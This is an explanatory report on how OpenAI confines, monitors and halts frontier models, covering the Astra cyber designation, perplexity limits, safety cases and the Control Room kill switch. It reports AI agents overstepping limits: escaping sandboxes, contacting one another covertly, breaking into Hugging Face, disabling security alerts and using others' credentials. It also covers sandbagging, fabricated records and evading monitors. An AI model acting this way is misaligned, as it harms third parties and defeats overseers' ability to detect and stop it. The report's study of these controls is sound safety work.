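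OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the model's weights. It extended its monitoring for risky actions and signs of misalignment, and promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said its assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI told the White House about the delay to Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

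The framework's requirements at this point depend on how one reads it. For models that have reached Critical "or are forecasted to reach" it, OpenAI must add safety and security controls during development, which it did. For models that are Critical, it must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This stricter rule would have applied if OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as crossing the threshold, as it had with some earlier models. Instead, OpenAI slowed development and let some work continue.

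On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

The strictest controls applied to Astra and other cyber-related work. Some of Astra's training and testing already met the new standards, but many workloads remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. After the finding about Astra, it also began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major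 frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

The threshold probably did not prompt all of these safeguards. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, and some of the new rules applied to any model at least as capable as Sol. Monitoring all of Astra's tool use is the clearest example of a safeguard that resulted from the capability finding itself.

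On 1 September, OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical. It said that, given suitable tools and access, the model could discover unknown vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and build exploits for them "without a person guiding each step". This is slightly weaker than the framework's definition, which requires the model to work "without human intervention". An agent that asked a person for advice once a day would fit the announcement but arguably not the framework. The difference may only be one of style, since the announcement was for a general audience.

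At the Critical level, OpenAI needed safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk during development as well as before release. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* reported that OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards were good enough for release on the same day that it rated Astra Critical. This was 25 days after OpenAI first said that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

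OpenAI may have used those weeks well, building the safeguards while its testers finished their work, so that it no longer needed a halt by the time it was sure. Or it may have been able to delay the formal designation until the safeguards were ready, in which case the rule about halting development would hardly ever apply. The public record doesn't show which is right. It would help to set a deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical once a developer "cannot rule out" that it is, and to require the developer to treat the model as Critical until then.

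OpenAI planned to limit Astra's strongest cyber tools to a small group of testers and to release a version with more safeguards broadly. It warned that these safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse or unauthorised behaviour, even when the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. If that happened, a user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex might have to review the flagged action, while a task running through the company's programming interface would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI accepted this inconvenience for ordinary users so that it could release a Critical model.

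The approval did not automatically extend to Astra's successor. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### When the tests stop working

A test saturates when models score so highly on it that their results no longer show which is more capable. This is a bigger problem for safety thresholds than for product comparisons, because developers can no longer use the test to rule out dangerous capabilities. If every new model breaks into all ten practice networks, the developer doesn't know whether the latest one could also break into a bank's network.

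Developers can build harder tests, though these take time and may also saturate within months. OpenAI's other options are to have experts investigate more deeply or to assume, as a precaution, that a model has crossed the threshold. This assumption works well once or twice, but if a developer has to make it for every new model, the threshold no longer distinguishes slightly dangerous models from extremely dangerous ones.

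Another approach is to test models on problems that nobody has solved. OpenAI has been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, according to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A model can't have memorised the answers, and there are plenty of such problems. But these tests measure mathematical ability, and someone still has to work out what that implies about a model's ability to attack a power station.

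Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave well only during the test, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's governance framework includes a mild form of this in its lowest tier for loss of control, which describes a model that can understand it is under evaluation if prompted and "may subtly underperform when instructed". Pachocki expects models to become better at noticing both tests and training, and expects the main current methods of checking their alignment to become less effective.

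Models that recognise when they are being tested probably cause more trouble for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. Such a model can pass a test of behaviour just by doing what its developer wants during the test, but to hide its hacking ability it has to underperform consistently across many tasks without looking suspicious.

To deal with sandbagging, OpenAI says testers should find a method that overcomes it or use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model could do if it tried. For example, they could train a copy of the model on similar tasks to bring out an ability it had been hiding, and assume the original is at least that good. This is sensible, but it relies on testers suspecting sandbagging. If the model hides its ability well enough, they will see what looks like an ordinary low score and have no reason to look for an upper bound.

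### A shared limit, measured in perplexity

In his essay, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a threshold based on how well a model predicts text rather than on what it can do. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain score until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

The measure is called perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Developers test it on text that was not in its training data and check how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

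log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ to the correct second token, and so on. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. For example, a model that always narrows the next token down to ten equally likely options has a perplexity of 10 (HeadTopics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*, 2026). Lower values are better, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

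OpenAI measures this on its own internal code. The table shows some of the published scores. The middle column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, assuming natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
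| 0.76 | 47% | A later OpenAI model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with recent abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, though a change from 40% to 47% may look small. He admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He also uses this point to argue for the measure, because a capability test detects only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, while a limit on perplexity would also apply to abilities that nobody had anticipated.

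Pachocki wants a limit soon because he thinks that as early as 2027, AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not quickly enough to make it safe to accelerate as much as possible.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, even if the systems are perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should pass each new capability threshold only after demonstrating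 that they have sufficient safeguards. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity and other tests.

To pass the first threshold, developers would have to show evidence of monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI chose this criterion because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

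Monitorability is a good first requirement, because most other safeguards for agents depend on somebody noticing a problem. But developers might improve the score without improving the model, for instance by testing it only on crude kinds of cheating that even a weak monitor would catch. A standard would therefore have to specify which kinds of misbehaviour monitors must detect, and ideally someone other than the developer would choose them.

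### Is perplexity the right measure?

Perplexity mostly reflects pretraining and misses much of what developers do afterwards, such as teaching a model to reason at length before answering. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separated them. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 might therefore have allowed all of that progress.

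Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, so he wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. That is reasonable, but it brings back the capability tests whose problems made perplexity attractive. Perplexity may still be useful as an early warning, because a developer can measure it before training the model to act as an agent. A model at that stage also seems less likely to sandbag.

Different companies' scores are also difficult to compare. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, and a model that predicts longer tokens has a harder task at each step. Developers also use different training data, so a model trained on a lot of code will do better on OpenAI's test than an equally capable model trained on less.

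Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible under favourable conditions. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported a score of 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte, which measures prediction error relative to the size of the text rather than the number of tokens. The industry would also need test data that everybody can use and nobody has trained on. OpenAI's internal code is secret, which keeps it out of other companies' training data but also stops most outsiders from checking the published figures.

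Log-perplexity scores may be harder to interpret as models improve. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near that minimum, while each small gain represents a larger jump in intelligence. If so, evenly spaced thresholds would allow increasingly large jumps in ability between them.

Other critics question what the scores show. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be a measurement artefact, although thezvi doubts this. A more important objection, from thezvi, is that perplexity and mathematical ability could have improved together without one causing the other. If the two are only loosely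 linked, a model could become dangerous well before it reached the agreed limit.

Even so, a limit based on perplexity has some advantages over a limit on training compute. Developers keep finding ways to build better models with the same amount of compute, and a compute limit would not account for these improvements. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, described perplexity as a natural metric for limits and hoped that other companies would publish their scores.

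The largest gap is that OpenAI hasn't said what the limits would be, and Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. His essay gives a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a milestone but doesn't specify how to measure success or who would verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted, citing Reuters. OpenAI also doesn't explain how a score for predicting text would show how far a system had surpassed people. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

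Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether competitors would accept such a limit, particularly Anthropic, but also developers who publish their models' weights. According to thezvi, Anthropic prefers capability tests but hasn't named a specific alternative. The company may also be unable to publish its scores for now, because its recent sale of shares to the public legally restricts what it can disclose until 14 December.

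### Minimum safeguards for automated AI research

Pachocki also proposed safeguards that developers should have ready before they first use models in the 0.68–0.70 range. They should agree on how to evaluate these models and how much to disclose about them, and have their safety cases red-teamed, meaning that people deliberately look for ways the argument for safety could fail. "First used" would include use inside the company, long before a release.

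In an earlier post on policy, OpenAI said automated AI researchers should work under human supervision and help to make the next generation of AI safer as well as more capable. It called on governments to develop common ways of measuring progress towards automated research, and to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI thinks developers should slow down if they can't otherwise meet some of these standards.

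These proposals go well beyond OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires only security controls for a model that reaches High capability in self-improvement. OpenAI could close much of that gap without waiting for competitors or governments, for example by requiring a red-teamed safety case and a minimum level of monitorability before any High model does AI research inside the company.

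## How are models confined during training and internal use?

Developers confine their models mainly through routine measures that apply whether or not anyone suspects a problem. OpenAI's November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is probably the fullest public account of these measures. It describes four layers of protection: the model's own alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it, or alert staff in time to intervene.

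The categories in the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* are similar to OpenAI's four layers, except that they include one for limiting the model's abilities themselves, for example by leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

### Why the mix of protections changes

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research (which includes training and testing), internal deployment, and external deployment. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during research because it doesn't yet know how well the model will behave. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies increasingly on alignment and on controls in the software around the model.

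This order follows from how much isolation interferes with the model's work at each stage. A model that is learning to fix bugs can practise on copies of old code, so a sandbox interferes little. An engineer who wants the same model to fix the company's own code has to let it into the company's systems. OpenAI therefore relies most on the model's good behaviour when the model has the most access. This is only safe if the evidence from the research stage is good, and much of that evidence comes from tests in artificial settings.

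OpenAI had to revise its internal controls in July 2026, when it paused employees' use of a model that could work for long periods without supervision. It restored access with a new monitor and better tools for inspecting what the model had done. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one of the missed actions, the model started a second session with a more permissive setting than the task needed.

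The result is encouraging, but the test was small and used misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about. Also, when the monitor raises a false alarm, the user can let the model continue. The user is well placed to know what the task required, but also wants the task finished.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. This is the company's strictest measure, set out on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

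These models still have to learn to browse, since many of them will power agents that use websites and apps on people's behalf. OpenAI therefore built an "offline world", a large indexed collection of saved web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents there can use browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but can communicate only with agents they are authorised to contact. OpenAI says that training and "most evaluation" don't need the live internet, so some testing may still use it.

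IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes the company as saying that the boundary has to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". This is a more demanding standard than the one for a sandbox that runs ordinary buggy software, which only has to withstand accidents.

A model with "no internet access" can still have some outside connections. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reduced the connections through which a model might get out, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the company's own testers then found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services. OpenAI has since patched them and tightened its network restrictions. Complete isolation isn't feasible yet because some monitoring and testing requires outside connections, according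 to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Engineers therefore have to keep finding and closing paths that the ban on internet access doesn't close by itself.

In September, before OpenAI announced the rule, a configuration mistake let a model in training get out of the offline world, and OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents running on its best hacking models attack the research environment, which used hundreds of billions of tokens. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI reported that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and ways to communicate between machines that should have been separate. It said they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from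 the company's monitors.

That is a weaker claim than saying no route existed. It also depends on the monitors as much as on the barriers, so it would stop being true if a model became better at hiding from them. The attackers were also today's models, while a training run is meant to produce a better one. OpenAI's response is to repeat the attacks continuously, and it has reserved substantial compute for this.

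OpenAI intends to keep the rule until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget noted that OpenAI didn't describe those improvements. The company's stated reasons for the rule are the current state of alignment research, monitoring, and internet infrastructure security. The last is mostly outside OpenAI's control, since other people run the websites a model might attack. OpenAI has published no test for any of the three, so it could lift the rule as soon as it felt ready.

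Isolation also makes research slower. Steven Adler had earlier told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the safety benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone, as the Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026) reported. In September, an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI said that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need access to many different tools and resources. OpenAI seems to have found a compromise that cuts the models off from the internet without moving the researchers to the data centres.

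### Routine monitoring

Until August, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal deployment and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which the company considered the riskiest. It didn't cover every training or testing job in which a model used tools. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools.

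OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response. The first layer is a set of probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to a reviewing model. Difficult cases go on to an investigative agent and then to a longer automated investigation. Together, the later layers check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

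OpenAI uses lightweight detectors first because running the most thorough investigator on every token would take far too much compute. Monitoring still takes substantial compute, an estimated 20% of what the model uses for inference (generating its output), though this varies a lot between jobs. If a training run spends 1,000 hours of chip time on inference, monitoring would need about another 200. The estimate doesn't apply to the rest of the run, such as updating the model's weights, so the run's total compute rises by less than 20%. OpenAI has said it won't pass the expense directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

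Later layers in a chain like this can catch only the misbehaviour that earlier ones pass on. Suppose the probes flag 90% of serious misbehaviour, and the later layers correctly identify 95% of the misbehaviour they receive. The system then catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and even perfect investigators could not raise this above 90%. The probes therefore need high recall (they must miss very little), even if this produces many false alarms.

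OpenAI checks the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. The audits could be especially useful if reviewers also sample traffic that no probe flagged, because it would contain any misbehaviour the first layer missed.

### A safety case for a training run

On 29 September, OpenAI published practices for reinforcement learning, grouped under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Together, these three parts are meant to let a developer make a safety case for a frontier training run. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards".

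*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries and treats them as arguments about deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended them to development. They are hard to apply to training because the model keeps changing, unlike an aircraft's design, which stays the same while engineers argue about it. The argument has to cover versions of the model that don't exist when somebody approves the run.

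A safety case along OpenAI's lines would make three main claims.

| Part | What the developer would argue | Evidence and practices OpenAI suggests | How the argument could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Training does not teach the model to misbehave. | Agents and people remove tasks that reward cheating; graders penalise attempts to exploit the test; staff track whether the model notices tests, with thresholds that block progress. | The model behaves differently when it recognises a test. |
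| Containment | A model that misbehaved could not reach anything outside its environment. | Versions of the model from the current run attack the sandbox and every service it can touch, including the store of saved web pages. | A later version finds a flaw that the earlier ones missed. |
| Monitoring | Staff would notice misbehaviour and stop the run before it did harm. | Live monitoring has high recall and can pause a run automatically; the developer stores transcripts so that nobody can alter them. | The monitors miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody expected. |

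OpenAI also recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, mainly to protect monitoring. If a grader penalised suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down but still act on them, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

Having three parts makes the argument stronger, but by less than multiplying their failure rates would imply, because the failures are likely to be related. If each part failed in one run out of 100 and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together in one run out of a million. But a model that can hack well enough to find a hole in its sandbox is probably also better than average at avoiding monitors, and if training has taught it to cheat, it may try to escape the sandbox and avoid the monitors together. A useful safety case would need to cover what still protects people in that situation.

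OpenAI calls all this an aspiration because, it says, the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard for safety cases for AI to be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A new model may be able to do things that earlier models gave no sign of, so evidence about an old model can't be relied on for a new one.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* shows that the evidence is still incomplete. The company tests models on fixed sets of tasks, observes them in training and real use, and has auditor agents look for ways to make them misbehave. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. But some failures are too rare to show up in ordinary use, and OpenAI's researchers may use models differently from other people. Safeguards that block an action also prevent OpenAI from seeing what the model would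 have done next.

Test results are also harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested, and such models do not always behave better when tested. OpenAI found that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still useful for comparing models, since those that did better in them tended to do better in practice too. Training offline may make recognition more likely, because small inconsistencies in a simulated environment can reveal to a model that it is artificial. Cutting off the live internet makes training safer, but it could also make good behaviour during training less informative about what a model will do on real websites.

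Dividing a safety case's claims into smaller, testable ones can make it more rigorous. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes four that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI: that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use is the easiest to disprove, since one clear example would be enough, but it is very hard to prove because it depends on monitors being able to detect that reasoning.

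OpenAI has started to require safety cases before these problems are solved. In October, it made large-scale red-teaming part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), which describes the company's system for halting research jobs in which a model acts as an agent, reports that by November staff had to link every such job to an approved safety case. This is progress, because someone now has to argue that the job is safe before it starts. How much protection this provides depends on the standard for approval, and in September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices.

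The September practices also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment, where isolation is weaker and a written argument might be needed even more.

### What Anthropic, Google and others have published

Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its rule, according to InfoCom. Which company acted first is unclear, because OpenAI was already using its offline world in September. TechCentral.ie describes Anthropic's change as disabling live web access for internal evaluations. That matters because the Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation, and OpenAI's rule allows exceptions in evaluations.

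Anthropic had a version of the safety case before OpenAI did. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's 2025 policy included an "affirmative case" on misalignment, in which the company would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The misalignment argument in its August 2026 Risk Report serves much the same purpose. Anthropic publishes an argument about its models in general every few months, which outsiders can read even if parts are redacted. OpenAI instead ties its safety cases to particular jobs, so it can stop a risky job before it starts.

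Google DeepMind's 2025 framework addresses confinement mainly through an approval process. When a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. The framework doesn't specify what the plan must contain, so an outsider can't tell from it whether a model in training could reach the internet. However, the framework's safety-case reviews for some internal deployments go further than OpenAI's September practices.

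The day before OpenAI published its practices, Nvidia offered developers an open-source platform of controls and security layers to keep agents inside their sandboxes, The Indian Express reported. This could help smaller developers, who can't use hundreds of billions of tokens to attack their own systems, but a single flaw in the platform would affect every developer that relied on it.

### Does containment fail where detection lags?

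An agent can cause trouble without leaving its sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) cites tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The test environment worked as its builders intended, but the agents were able to do more than they were authorised to do.

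OpenAI's internet rule would prevent this problem in training, because the agents would have no live internet to misuse. It does much less for internal deployment, where staff give agents access to real systems to work on. In that setting, developers have to limit each agent's permissions to what its task requires and monitor how it uses them.

That makes detection very important. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that people can't contain or control what they can't see. She says AI companies moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer's incidents, but the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what the models can do.

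Verma's argument is too strong if taken literally, because a model with no connection to the outside world can't attack a website, whether or not anyone is watching it. Isolation is most useful when detection is poor, which is a good reason for OpenAI to rely on it early in a model's life. But the argument does apply to isolation that has unknown flaws, and OpenAI's testers found many. If monitors can't detect a model using such a flaw, staff will believe the sandbox is working and may give the next model more freedom.

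According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI says its monitors currently catch all attempts to get around its security, but acknowledges that more powerful models may find weaknesses it doesn't know about. The claim is most convincing for red-teaming, because the testers know what their agents tried and can count what the monitors missed. Nobody has such a list for ordinary work, so a successful evasion there would look the same as no attempt at all. OpenAI also says that its monitors may miss misbehaviour.

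Detection can also fail when an agent has no intent to deceive. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. Better monitoring might have caught the mistake sooner, and tighter permissions would have made it harmless by preventing the agent from changing the alert settings.

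## What happens when a model breaks its limits?

When a monitor catches a model doing something forbidden, staff have to judge the alert, stop the model, remove its access, tell anyone it harmed and decide when it can run again. OpenAI has published fairly specific rules for the early steps, and wrote most of them after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. It has published only an outline of its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, so outsiders must infer the later steps from what the company did that year.

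### The first hour

OpenAI's strictest response starts when a model's behaviour likely violates a critical security boundary. Under rules OpenAI published on 18 August, this sets off a highest-priority alert that pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the run. An engineer who can't work out what happened within half an hour has to stop it. If the rule required proof of misbehaviour, the run would continue while the evidence was unclear.

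OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging the activity. Its Control Room system, in place since November, can stop a research job within 35 seconds. If each stage takes its full time, the model keeps running for about 61 minutes (30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds).

The 61-minute count starts only when the monitors notice something, so if they miss a model's misbehaviour for a week, the response takes a week and 61 minutes. An hour is also a long time for these agents. During the July break-in, one agent gave another a six-minute deadline.

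OpenAI has since sped up its alerts. By late October, top-priority alerts generally reached the security and training teams within 15 minutes, according to the technology outlet Diario TI's summary of the company's post on detecting misalignment. That would cut the total to about 46 minutes.

All of this depends on somebody being on call. OpenAI's monitors raise too many false alarms for it to page people around the clock about everything, so it does that only for frontier training. For most other work, including evaluations, it sends pages only during working hours, and it has turned them off for internal use of Codex, its coding tool. An alert about an evaluation at six on a Friday evening might therefore wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning.

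An automatic pause would solve most of this problem, because the model would stop if nobody responded to an alert. OpenAI recommended one in its practices for reinforcement learning on 29 September, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A month later, it was still building its own safeguard to pause activity when nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

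To check for misbehaviour that its probes miss, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the next layer of review. If the probes missed 100 out of 1,000 serious acts, the sample would include about five of them. That is too few to add much protection but enough, over time, to estimate how much the probes are missing.

### How Control Room stops a job

Control Room now assigns an identifier to every research job at OpenAI. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the inference engine (the system that runs the model) checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a person or a monitor has stopped the job, the engine rejects the request.

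The research program may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Raj says OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because its research code is scattered across teams and changes constantly. If each team had to build the safeguard into its own code, some of that code would probably lack it.

The 35 seconds are a maximum, counted from when Control Room receives the instruction, according to OpenAI's wording in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The delay occurs because the engines handle so many requests that they cache recent permissions for a short time, so a job can briefly keep using a permission that Control Room has withdrawn. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero, which would save little time compared with the half-hour that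 people have to decide.

If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines deny every request until it works again. The Insider reported in November that this already applied to research on frontier models and would cover other research within days. This design suits models that damage the systems around them. In July, OpenAI's agents made so many requests to an internal service that it stopped working. An agent that did the same to Control Room would cut off itself and every other model in research.

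OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside Control Room, which is sensible because Control Room can't stop a job that doesn't go through its permission check. CIOL notes that the company hasn't published independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped a job and how many of those stops were false alarms.

Cutting off a model's output does not undo what it has already done. If an agent has started a program on another company's server and stolen a password, the program will keep running and the password will work until somebody changes it. A containment plan therefore has to cover both stopping the agent and searching for anything it left behind.

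Control Room covers only research. For customers, OpenAI runs a version of its monitors on models above the Critical cyber threshold when they use tools. These monitors can pause a conversation, and business customers can receive an automatic alert, but OpenAI doesn't routinely pass the cases to its own reviewers. The monitors also miss some requests made through OpenAI's APIs, and they have less context when OpenAI has agreed not to keep a customer's data. The first person to deal with an agent that misbehaves after release may therefore be a customer's engineer who has never seen OpenAI's response plan.

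### Removing access, telling others and restarting

OpenAI's public rules are much less detailed about what happens after the pause. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. A containment plan should answer these questions, but the post doesn't.

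The company's response in July gives some idea of what they might be. It quarantined the weights of the model that was mainly responsible. It also paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed each job separately before letting it resume.

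This is a reasonable order. Cutting off tools for all agents is crude, but it works even when nobody knows which ones are involved. A plan written in advance could also list the passwords to revoke and name the few people who may still run the model for the investigation.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement on 21 July, the day after it discovered this involvement. Its August posts set no deadline for telling other organisations that one of its models may have attacked them. A deadline would matter because a victim can change its passwords only once it knows about the attack, and it may need the attacker's records to find out which ones to change.

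A developer may also have to share evidence with people who have no part in the repairs. In August, 31 members of Congress asked OpenAI for internal logs of the incident. OpenAI replied on 2 September with a description of its work on automatic shutdown, but did not hand over the logs. Greg Casar, the congressman who led the request, called this "deeply concerning", according to Digital Trends. Such logs may contain details that would help other attackers, so OpenAI had some reason to withhold them from Congress. It could still have let a trusted outsider read them, and to some extent it did. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate its account of the models' actions, while METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the control of AI systems, assessed the models' behaviour.

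### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI took almost two months to understand what its agents were doing. The behavior came mainly from a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never intended to release.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service. |
| 26 May | An agent gains unintended access to the internet. |
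| Late May | An internal team observes agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident. |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. Agents regain internet access the same day. |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems. |
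| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents' activity, and they begin stopping the evaluations. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face, notifies the company and discloses its involvement. |

OpenAI's alert came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet and eight days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had told the public about an intrusion three days before the alert, without knowing where it came from.

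Misalignment monitors would have helped, and OpenAI had none running on these evaluations. But its staff had seen the behaviour in May, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. Requiring staff to report any unauthorised internet access by a model to the head of security the same day would have taken almost no effort, and might have prevented the break-in.

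The restart on 8 July was probably the most avoidable mistake. OpenAI treated the outage as a security problem in one service, so it removed the exposed passwords, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service. It did not find out why its agents had been abusing the service. Those agents were still trying to solve the same tasks, and they found another way out within hours.

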